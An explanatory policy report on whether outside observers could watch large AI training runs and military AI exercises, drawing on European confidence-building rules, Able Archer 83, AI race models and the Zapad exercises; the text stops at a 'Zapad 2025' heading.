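# Outside observers at large AI training runs and military AI exercises

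## What would outside observers be for?

Outside observers are people whom a state allows to watch an activity that other states might otherwise misread. Armies have used them for half a century. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, announce them in advance and let each other's observers attend (Puscas, 2024, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*). Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They make a state's conduct easier to interpret without reducing its forces. A newer question is whether observers could also calm fears about artificial intelligence in two very different places: the data centers where companies train AI models and the exercises where armed forces try out AI.

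Suppose a government announces that a company on its territory will spend the next three months training a large AI model at a named site, and invites a rival government to send six people. The visitors walk past rows of cabinets, see the cooling plant and electrical substation, hear a briefing on what the model is for, and question the engineers. They want to learn whether the project is roughly as large as the host announced, who is running it, and whether their own government has reason to be alarmed.

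At a military exercise, foreign officers might observe an army testing a few dozen armed drones that find targets and steer themselves. They would watch from a stand and later sit in the control tent. They would want to know that the exercise is no cover for an attack, at what point a human approves a strike, and whether the drones return when ordered. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre pointed out that a drone out of radio contact will continue its mission even after leaders have agreed to stop fighting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relays a related warning that if one side's military AI causes an accident and the other side mistakes it for aggression, it would be extremely hard to calm things down.

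Neither visit has taken place, as far as anyone has reported.

### Training runs and military AI exercises

A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers, and training uses large amounts of text, images and other data to adjust them a little at a time until the model's output improves. Engineers measure this work in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and call the total "compute", a word they also use for the chips that perform it.

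A large training run needs a large building. In the mid-2020s, such a run might take roughly 10^26 operations, on chips that can each perform roughly 10^15 a second. One chip would need more than 3,000 years. Thirty thousand chips would need a little over three months, if each lost 60 percent of its theoretical speed to waiting and moving data. They normally sit close together because each works on part of the same calculation and has to keep exchanging results with the others. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw a kilowatt or more, the site needs at least 30 megawatts continuously, about as much as 25,000 American homes. The same chips can later run the finished model to answer requests or do work, which engineers call inference.

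Outside observation is conceivable only because large training runs need so much hardware, which gives observers a site to inspect that a program written on a laptop would not. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focused on training with very large numbers of specialized chips because that seemed relatively tractable to verify.

A military AI exercise can be a field trial of autonomous systems, like the drones on the coast, or a command exercise, in which staff officers fight an imaginary war with the help of decision-support software. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) lists summarizing intelligence, picking targets and labeling satellite images among the jobs that general-purpose language models can now do for a military. An observer at a field trial can watch the systems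 operate, while an observer at a command exercise sees people at screens and can note how long they take to accept a recommendation. Horowitz and Scharre point out that outsiders can watch how an autonomous system behaves but cannot see the programming that makes it behave that way.

### Reassurance, warning and compliance

Proposals for outside observers tend to conflate three purposes that require very different visits: reassuring a rival about the host's intentions, warning the rival of a coming capability, and proving that the host is keeping to a limit.

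| Aim | Question at a data center | Question at an exercise | Least access that could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Is this the run the host announced? | Is this only an exercise? | Advance notice and a guided visit |
| Warning | What will the model be able to do? | What can these drones do that last year's could not? | Tests of the system, or trustworthy test results |
| Compliance | Did the run stay under the limit, and is there another one elsewhere? | Does a human approve every strike, off the range as well as on it? | Rights to search, measure and question, at undeclared sites too |

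Of the purposes observers could serve, reassurance requires the least access. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. Even if an AI-enabled disarming strike is technically infeasible, the fear that a rival is close to being able to carry one out could provoke a preventive attack. Mueller lists transparency among the ways to reduce this fear. When observers are there to reassure, the host can choose their route and hours. This is observation in the strict sense, in which invited outsiders watch under the host's rules and have no right to search or test.

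A guided visit may not provide much reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince others that it would not use a decisive AI lead against them. It describes private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", since a state with bad intentions can offer them as easily as one with good intentions. It also identifies two other problems. Conduct today reveals little about conduct after a large shift in power (the "power shift problem"), and governments and their aims change (the "type shift problem"). A data center tour faces both. Even if it correctly convinces visitors that the engineers mean well, it can't show them what a different cabinet would do with the model two years later.

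So the ranking holds only for modest claims about the present, such as "this exercise is an exercise". No degree of access would be enough to verify the ambitious claim that a state will never exploit an overwhelming advantage, because the evidence does not exist yet. Patell and Guest offer a reason to try anyway, which is that a rival unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only enough reassurance to keep it from starting a war.

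To give warning, observers need to know what the system can do, and they can learn little about that from the building. The size of a training run gives a hint. But the people in charge may not know the answer themselves. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that new abilities often come to light only when someone tests the model after training. A delegation that arrives halfway through a run is therefore too early, however candid its hosts. It could wait for the host's published test results, but the same proceedings note that outsiders struggle to confirm these, and that adversaries have reasons to overstate or understate what their models can do. The delegation would therefore need to test the model itself, or watch a test closely enough to trust it. Even testing gives only a partial view,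 since no team has time to try everything (Shoker and colleagues, 2024).

Proving compliance is the most demanding purpose. It first requires a limit, such as Baker's example of a rule that training must stop if a model's skill at cyberattack reaches a set score on an agreed test. The verifier (the party that checks) then has to establish that declared sites, the data centers the host has reported, are being used as the host says, and that no undeclared site is being used for something else. Observation cannot settle either point. The verifier needs inspections, meaning visits under agreed rights to look, count, measure or sample, and its own satellites and intelligence for undeclared sites. Verification is the whole process of judging from all this evidence whether a party is keeping its word.

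Inspectors can miss hidden activity when their access is limited. According to Baker, a nuclear inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Patell and Guest think that ruling out hidden AI systems might mean tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country. AI is also harder to inspect because the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemical inspector can check for sarin, which has no civilian use, but an AI inspector has to ask, in the words of Uppsala University (2026), "is this capability dangerous?" Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, conclude that military and civilian AI are so entangled that verification would require access to a state's military and economic secrets. They therefore regard traditional arms control as a poor fit for AI.

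Confusing the aims causes practical problems. A host may claim that showing a delegation around proved its compliance, when it did not. An observer who came to look for warning signs and keeps asking about test scores will seem like a spy to a host who meant the visit as reassurance.

### Who would go

Diplomats and military attachés (officers posted to an embassy) are the traditional choice of observer. An attaché can judge whether the number of vehicles, fuel trucks and field hospitals on a range fits the exercise the host announced, and a diplomat can judge who defers to whom in a briefing. Neither can learn much from looking at a rack of chips, and governments do not always send people with the relevant expertise. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and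 foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* treats this mismatch as a problem to fix.

A rival's inspectors have the strongest motive to look hard. Under the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, inspectors counted missiles, read their serial numbers and watched them being destroyed. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) describes how states might inspect each other's data centers in a similar way. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes much further and proposes sending human auditors into American and Chinese AI laboratories to monitor their research. Such auditors would need to be capable AI engineers, and their expertise would make a host nervous about them.

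An international inspectorate might be easier to accept. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure nuclear material and check it against each state's accounts. They are good at routine measurement, but Baker notes that they rely on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes drawing states into new institutions by making a supply of advanced chips conditional on participation. Two groups at the 2023 workshop called the IAEA comparison overused and possibly misleading. They had a point, at least about capability, because an inspector can weigh uranium but has no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is.

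Neutral states could also supply observers. The 1953 armistice in Korea relied on officers from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, with two of the countries nominated by each side. A neutral observer can credibly report that a visit took place and that the host kept to the agreed program. But few neutral countries have many people who have managed a large training run, so their technical judgments would carry less weight.

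The people with the most relevant skills mostly work for AI companies or for the private organizations that test AI models. Some of these testers now work as embedded evaluators, inside a company and with access to its models, records and staff. They can judge what a model does but have no particular training in judging whether an armored brigade is preparing to move, so a team for the coastal range would need quite different skills from a team for the data center. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* calls for formal cooperation between AI safety researchers and arms-control specialists, and this gap in skills is a good argument for it.

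### How the idea developed

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre list four classes of confidence-building measure, taken from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, allowing inspections and observers, agreeing "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting readiness and operations. Their own ideas for AI include talks between militaries, common testing standards, visible markings on autonomous vehicles, zones closed to such vehicles, and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. They do not propose observers. The closest they come is an agreement on how autonomous craft should behave when they meet at sea or in the air, which they favor partly because other countries could see whether a craft was obeying it.

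Two years later OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held the workshop whose proceedings Shoker and colleagues wrote up. The participants settled on six measures:

- crisis hotlines, which could help establish whether a person or a machine was behind an incident;
- sharing reports of incidents and near misses;
- model, transparency and system cards, which are documents setting out a model's intended uses, limits and test results;
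- content provenance and watermarks, which help people recognize AI-made material;
- joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful or unexpected behavior out of a model) and table-top crisis exercises;
- sharing datasets and evaluations, for example collections of requests that a model ought to refuse.

The proceedings mention inviting observers to military exercises only as a historical example. Their section on "observation and verification" discusses existing treaties and export controls on chips but doesn't add a seventh measure. The reason may be one suggested in their conclusion, that states expecting to lose out from such measures could make more intrusive monitoring politically intractable in the near term.

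In March 2024 four of the same writers proposed something closer to a visit, in which two or more governments could red-team a model together in private so that each could watch its behavior directly in a controlled setting. However, the visitors would be watching a finished model. In July 2024 Puscas wrote that governments had not yet held any advanced multilateral discussion of what confidence-building measures for AI might look like.

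There seems to be no published proposal to invite foreign observers to a training run as guests, in the Helsinki manner. Two studies from the spring of 2023 come close. In March, Yonadav Shavit described a technical method for checking rules on large training runs, which relies in part on inspecting data-center chips. Baker's April study, which cites Shavit's, discusses inspectors at AI data centers in some detail, but it analyzes what a treaty might require and calls its inspection scheme hypothetical. Later texts such as *The GPT Dilemma* and *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also discuss inspectors, who in the latter would question staff and examine hardware by hand.

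European states took these steps in a different order, starting with voluntary observation in 1975. They gave each other a right of on-site inspection in the Stockholm Document of 1986 and kept it in the Vienna Document of 1990, which added yearly exchanges of military information. Writers on AI have mostly gone straight from proposing hotlines and published documents to proposing inspectors with access to company logs. One likely reason is that observers, who can at least count tanks at military maneuvers, would see only a warehouse full of computers at a training run unless they were allowed to run tests.

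## When does knowing more about a rival lower the danger?

The case for inviting observers rests on the idea that states often frighten one another by accident. A government that buys missiles to feel safer gives its neighbor a new reason to feel unsafe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *War Games* (D'Orazio 2012) applies it to military exercises, which may deter an attack over the years but risk raising tension in the weeks they take place.

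Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described in 1976 how the dilemma can turn into a spiral. Suppose country A's leaders enlarge their army because they are nervous. Country B's leaders know they have no plans to attack A, so they see no innocent reason for A to arm, and they arm in turn. A's leaders, who see their own buildup as plainly defensive, take B's response as proof they were right to be nervous. Both countries end up with larger armies and a worse opinion of each other.

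AI could make such misreadings more or less common. Horowitz and Scharre write in their CNAS paper that rivals could find a military's strength harder to judge as more of it comes from code. But they add that AI that collects and analyzes intelligence might make military power much easier to see. They also warn of a spiral in testing, in which each side rushes out unreliable systems because it believes the other is doing so.

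The "missile gap" of the 1950s shows how overestimating a rival can feed an arms buildup. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the U.S. Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 Washington learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, while the United States had 40. The correction did not stop the buildup that the error had helped start, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Observers might have corrected the error sooner, but Khrushchev had good reason to keep them out because he was bluffing.

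An invitation to observe is reassuring only if a guilty host would risk more by sending it than an innocent one would. Suppose a rival puts the chance that an exercise hides an attack at 10 percent. If innocent hosts invite observers nine times out of ten and attackers only one time in ten, an invitation lowers the chance to about 1 percent, and a refusal raises it to 50 percent. If attackers invite observers as often as innocent hosts do, the chance stays at 10 percent after an invitation. An army hiding an invasion force risks a lot by admitting foreign officers, but a government with a secret second data center risks very little by showing observers the first.

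### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 is the standard example of a misread exercise. For five days in November 1983, NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with limited nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack. Relations were already terrible. About ten weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and NATO was about to base new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Soviet leaders also knew that an exercise can hide an invasion, because they had used exercises as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

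The alarming version began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He recalled a telegram from 8 or 9 November that suggested Moscow feared a countdown to a nuclear first strike. In 1989 Leonard Perroots, who had been an American air force intelligence chief in Europe during the exercise, wrote that a Soviet air army had gone on alert and prepared to use nuclear weapons immediately. An intelligence advisory board then interviewed more than 75 people for the president and concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

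The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, defends this reading. It cites a February 1984 analysis in which the Soviet General Staff described NATO's 1983 exercises as hard to tell apart from preparations for real aggression. The documents are in dispute, and the State Department has removed 15 pages about Able Archer, including Perroots's memo, from its official history.

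*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that there was no war scare. East German military intelligence knew the script beforehand and reported that the nuclear phase reflected the aims of the exercise, not NATO's view of the world. The Soviet Politburo, which had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after Able Archer. The Warsaw Pact also lifted its alert on 9 November, the day the script moved on to nuclear weapons. Leaders who expected a real strike under cover of the exercise would hardly have lifted it then. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) adds that Perroots's evidence does not prove that any aircraft carried live nuclear weapons.

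Miles makes the stronger case about the top leadership. The General Staff analysis is good evidence that the exercises bothered Soviet officers, but it doesn't show that anyone was preparing to strike first. Both versions support the idea that information calms people down. Any panic in Moscow would have come from misreading an exercise, and if Moscow stayed calm, as Miles argues, much of the credit goes to an East German spy at NATO headquarters and to Soviet officers who monitored NATO's nuclear-release circuits every hour. Invited observers would have learned much less, because Able Archer was a command exercise with no mass of troops to count, and its most reassuring evidence was on communications lines that NATO would never have shown them.

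Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account but questions how much it can prove, since Able Archer took place every year and Moscow was used to it. An unfamiliar exercise would have been a harder test. The National Security Archive reports that by the spring of 1984 some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises.

### Racing in the open

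The dangers discussed so far come from false beliefs about a rival. In a race to build a new technology, accurate knowledge can also be dangerous, for example when one side learns that its rival is only a step behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) made this point with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

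Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose *s* = µ/2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*).
- If both capabilities are public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between them.

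In each case *s* stops at 1.

In one example, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6, on a scale that runs up to 2. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If both capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. The team behind would get nothing from losing, so it would give up nearly all its precautions to get ahead, and the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, making them public lowers the danger. The leader sees that its rival can't catch up and takes full precautions. If it didn't know the gap, it would run a 40 percent risk of disaster.

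Averaging over all possible pairs of capabilities gives the following chances of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (*e* = 0.5, µ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, with less enmity and a narrower range of capabilities, openness is safer than private knowledge. This complicates the model's best-known lesson, that information makes races more dangerous. Total ignorance is safest in both rows, but it's not much of a policy option. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to total ignorance because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A government paying for a large training run today knows much more about its own position.

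Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed one assumption of the older model, that the better team always wins. In their model luck also plays a part, and a parameter *m* ("decisiveness") sets how much a lead matters. If two states' performance levels are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))). With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 99 percent at *m* = 50.

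The case against openness therefore depends on how decisive the race is. For the rivals that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, who have an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and safer when it is below. When luck matters a lot, even evenly matched rivals can be careful without much reducing their chance of winning. Danger in the model also rises if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, which seems realistic for AI, since a company that comes second will usually have trained an AI system too.

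Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States revived its own delayed program and reached orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear bombs in secret and set off no comparable race. These examples show how the model could work, but they are weak evidence that it does, because they were chosen to fit the model's four categories. Classing South Africa as close behind a capable leader is also odd, since the powers it worried about were the United States and the Soviet Union.

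Where AI falls on this scale is a matter of judgment. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, and a new training run is often a larger version of the last. That is a reason to worry about showing rivals exactly how close they are. But neither model includes the danger that observers are supposed to reduce, which is that a state misreads an exercise and attacks. Disasters in both models come only from unsafe technology. The teams in them also have no way to check and enforce each other's precautions, which a visit might allow without revealing who is ahead.

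### Why the leader might refuse

Whether a host should want observers depends partly on how long it expects its lead to last. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley thinks it could appeal to both countries if they expect to keep developing AI, if neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if scrambling to answer a surprise would hurt them more than secrecy would help them. But a country that expects its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival, because it would be giving away its most valuable advantage.

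*The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither very small nor very large. The countries with the most to fear from each other may therefore be the least able to prevent a race this way.

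A visit that confirms a large lead has its own risks. In the race models, the side behind sees that it has lost and stops cutting corners, partly because the models give it no other option, but a real government could attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model of arming by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in which a strong state's estimate of how soon a rival will finish a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the program does. An expert who tours a training run might bring home such an estimate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that seeks AI dominance. A government that expected such sabotage would be reluctant to show rivals where its training runs take place.

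Revealing a small lead can also be dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a rival that is behind will wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is only moderately adversarial or not very capable. A capable and very hostile rival may take the risk sooner. A briefing on the host's progress could therefore calm some rivals but provoke others.

### What happens around real exercises

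Much of the evidence on whether military exercises provoke rivals comes from Korea. The United States and South Korea have held regular joint exercises since 1976, and North Korea routinely calls them rehearsals for war. D'Orazio compared the dates of exercises from 1998 through 2010 with weekly counts of hostile North Korean words and actions, which software had extracted from 6.5 million news documents. North Korea was not systematically more hostile in exercise weeks than in other weeks. D'Orazio suggests that advance notice is part of the reason, because North Korea knows the exercise is only an exercise and has time to prepare its usual response.

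There are signs of trouble around larger exercises, but studies of North Korea disagree. The National Interest's *How North Korea Perceives—and Responds—to U.S.-South Korea Joint Military Exercises* reports that D'Orazio found some significant changes during high-intensity exercises, though not in every type of North Korean behavior. It also reports that a 2016 study by Victor Cha and colleagues, CSIS's *How Provocative Are U.S.-ROK Exercises?*, found no unusual aggression. However, Bernhardt and Sukin (2021) used new data in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula* and found that North Korea systematically responds with aggression, which can include missile or nuclear tests, and responds more strongly to exercises that pose a greater threat.

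If Bernhardt and Sukin are right, notice may not reassure a state, because it can know that an exercise is only an exercise and still object to what is being rehearsed. Even if D'Orazio is right, D'Orazio's study can't show that notice kept tensions from rising, since it did not compare announced exercises with unannounced ones. It also did not measure the effect of foreign observers. North Korea's hostility is so constant that a small effect would be hard to detect.

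The political setting also matters. Blankenship (2022), in *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?*, reports that joint exercises deter adversaries when the participants are formal allies and do less when they are not. Joint exercises are common even between countries that would never fight side by side, so on their own they reveal little about anyone's intentions. Similarly, a foreign observer at a drone trial could see that the drones work without learning when the host means to use them.

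The most encouraging evidence comes from spy satellites. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, compared which countries had reconnaissance satellites with records of military disputes from 1950 to 2010. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they conclude that satellites make surprise attacks harder and seem to have made the world more peaceful. But countries with spy satellites also tend to be rich and powerful, so it is difficult to separate the effect of seeing more from the effects of wealth and power. Unlike invited observers, satellites also don't need the host's permission and can look at places the host would rather hide.

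These findings apply best to field exercises, where the fear is of a surprise attack and observers can see the troops, fuel and vehicles it would need. They don't apply well to training runs, because observers can learn very little about a model from the building where it is trained.

### Choosing what to reveal

Observation should help when a rival fears something worse than the truth and the truth is visible. An army testing forty drones, with no invasion force behind them, gains from letting foreign officers see that. It gains more if the visit comes early enough to affect their governments' decisions and if an army with something to hide would have refused it. At a data center, observation should help most when rumor has greatly exaggerated the project and neither side in the race expects a short lead to last.

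A visit will probably change nothing if the visitors already know what they are shown, as Soviet intelligence largely did in 1983, or if a dishonest host could stage the same tour. It will also do little to reassure a government that already understands an exercise but objects to its purpose.

An accurate progress report is most likely to do harm when rivals are hostile, closely matched and convinced that a small lead will decide everything, because it then gives both a reason to drop precautions. Revealing a large lead is also dangerous if the side behind believes the lead will be permanent and still has time to attack. In either situation, a host would do better to let visitors check its safety precautions and to say as little as possible about how soon the model will be finished.

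## How have foreign observers watched military exercises?

The first European rules on military exercises let each host decide whether to invite foreign observers. The *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, committed states to give 21 days' notice of maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometers of its European borders, according to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*.

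In September 1981, with Poland in political turmoil, the Soviet Union assembled about 100,000 troops nearby for an exercise called Zapad ("West"). Moscow gave notice but left out the name of the exercise and the number of troops. The United States called this a violation but could do little else, because nobody had a right to observe the exercise.

Diplomats began negotiating stricter rules in Stockholm in January 1984. For much of the first eighteen months, they argued over whether to adopt the broad declarations the Soviet Union wanted or the specific duties NATO wanted. The deadlock ended in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspectors on its own soil. Under the resulting Stockholm Document, a host had to invite observers from every other participating state once an exercise reached 17,000 troops. It could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only if it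 had announced the exercise a year ahead. Any state that doubted what it had been told could demand an inspection, and the host had no right to refuse. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

The current rules are in the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011). The OSCE (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) is the 57-state body that grew out of the Helsinki talks. Like its predecessors, the Vienna Document is a political commitment, not a treaty.

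| | Helsinki 1975 | Stockholm 1986 | Vienna 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires observers | None | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet or Russian territory covered | 250 km from the European borders | West of the Urals | West of the Urals |
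| Inspections a host must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year |

### What the host has to show

A state planning a large exercise writes to all the other states at least 42 days before the exercise starts. It gives the purpose, dates and area of the exercise, the headquarters in command, and the numbers of troops and major weapons. The table shows the troop and tank thresholds. An exercise with at least 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces also requires both notice and observers. Parachute drops and landings by sea or helicopter require notice at 3,000 troops and observers at 3,500.

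Each invited state may send two observers. The host briefs them at the start on the purpose and phases of the exercise, gives them a map and a daily schedule, and updates them on progress every day. It must let them see combat and support units from every division taking part. Where possible, they also visit smaller units and talk to commanders and soldiers. Observers may bring binoculars, cameras, voice recorders and hand-held night-vision devices, though the host can examine this equipment and restrict its use in sensitive places. They may ask for changes to the program, which the host should grant if it can. They must follow their guides, and the host can keep them out of restricted sites.

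Under a separate quota for inspections, a host need not accept more than three in a calendar year, or more than one from the same country. Up to four inspectors name an area, arrive at short notice and have 48 hours to search it from the ground, the air or both. The document also provides for evaluation visits, in which officers go to a base to check what the host government has reported about the unit there. Around 2010, states together carried out about 150 inspections and evaluation visits a year, according to the OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*.

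Suppose an army holds an exercise with two brigades, made up of 11,000 troops, 240 tanks, 400 armored combat vehicles and 150 artillery pieces. It must give 42 days' notice because more than 9,000 troops are taking part. It doesn't have to invite observers because the exercise is below every threshold that would require them. A worried neighbor can still request an inspection if the host's inspection quota hasn't been used up. If the army added 2,000 soldiers, it would have to invite all 56 other states, and up to 112 foreign officers could come.

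### Ways around the thresholds

The Vienna Document lets a host wait until an exercise begins to announce it if the troops themselves don't know about it beforehand, because an army has to surprise its troops to find out how fast they can react. The host has to invite observers to these exercises only if they last more than 72 hours. Russia held many such "snap" exercises from 2013. On 26 February 2014, President Vladimir Putin ordered one for about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day, Russian soldiers seized the parliament building in Crimea. Some Russian specialists have also wanted tighter rules. A reform paper from the PIR Center (2022), a Moscow research group, favored more openness about unannounced readiness checks.

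A government can also report a large exercise as several small ones. The thresholds apply to a single activity under a single operational command, so three exercises of 8,000 troops with three commanders require no notice, even if they start on the same day and rehearse the same war. Command exercises such as Able Archer 83 don't require notice either, because the rules cover only troops in the field.

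States can also avoid having to invite observers by holding exercises outside the zone, which stops at the Urals and so excludes Siberia, the Russian Far East, the United States and Canada. Russia announced 300,000 troops for its Vostok ("East") exercise of 2018, much of which took place beyond the Urals. Graef (2025) points out in *From crisis to strategy* that Russia has since fought in Ukraine with large amounts of equipment it had stored east of the mountains.

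These gaps were publicly known. *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes a resolution before the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly that year, which called for lower thresholds for notice. Graef counts more than 100 amendments proposed since 2011, of which the OSCE has adopted four, all minor. Every state has to agree to a change, including those that benefit from the gaps.

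### Zapad 2017 and 2021

The Zapad exercises, which Russia now holds with Belarus, show how hosts behave near the threshold. In 2017 the two countries declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have obliged them to invite observers. NATO governments believed the true total, including related activity elsewhere in Russia, was several times higher. Belarus still invited officers from seven nearby countries, including Poland, Ukraine and the three Baltic states, to watch for several days. Russia offered foreign officers a visitors' day. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, objected that this fell short of observation under the Vienna Document, which would have included proper briefings and conversations with soldiers.

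For Zapad 2021, Belarus declared 12,800 troops on its territory, while Russia's defense ministry put the whole exercise at up to 200,000. American officers attended, according to The Defense Post's *US Observes Russia-Belarus War Games for First Time Since 2022*. Totals of 12,700 and 12,800 suggest that planners had the limit in mind. They may have kept the Belarusian part below it, or only reported that they had. A foreign officer who spends a few days at one training ground would struggle to tell which.

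### The failure before February 2022

Russia had already begun to withdraw from the system by the time it prepared to invade Ukraine. In 2021 it ignored a Ukrainian request to explain military activity near the border and insisted it had no obligation to reply, according to an Arms Control Association account reported by the Armenian news site Mamul.am. In January 2022 Russia stopped accepting Vienna Document inspections, citing COVID-19 (Graef). Latvia was one of the countries it turned away, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*.

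Meanwhile, Russia was moving troops into Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve. On 26 January it told the OSCE that the exercise was too small to require notice, and a week later it dismissed fears of an invasion as "hysteria". According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026), other governments used the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity, which lets a worried state demand an explanation and then a meeting, but Russia did not attend any of the meetings.

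The exercise was due to end on 20 February. That day Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay, and four days later some of them crossed into Ukraine.

Satellites and intelligence had done much better. Publicly available commercial satellite images showed the buildup, and American officials had been warning since early December 2021 that Russia could attack with as many as 175,000 troops. In late January they added that Russia was moving blood supplies toward the front, which an army seldom needs for an exercise. Inspectors who could choose their own route might have found those supplies at a field hospital, but guests on a guided tour probably would not have. Neither group could have told from the tanks alone whether they were headed to an exercise or a war.

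The refusals gave other governments some reason to suspect more than an exercise, since a country that is only holding an exercise loses little by admitting four inspectors for two days. The pandemic made this evidence weaker, because an innocent government might also have cited it as a reason to refuse. The bigger problem was that a refusal had no consequences. The Vienna Document let states ask questions in public and put on record that Russia had not answered, but it was never meant to stop an army whose government had decided to attack.

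By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification actions in Ukraine, and 11 states had taken part in five in Russia, according to *Vienna Document*. Inspectors could not enter the parts of Ukraine outside government control, where their findings would have mattered most.

### Zapad 2025

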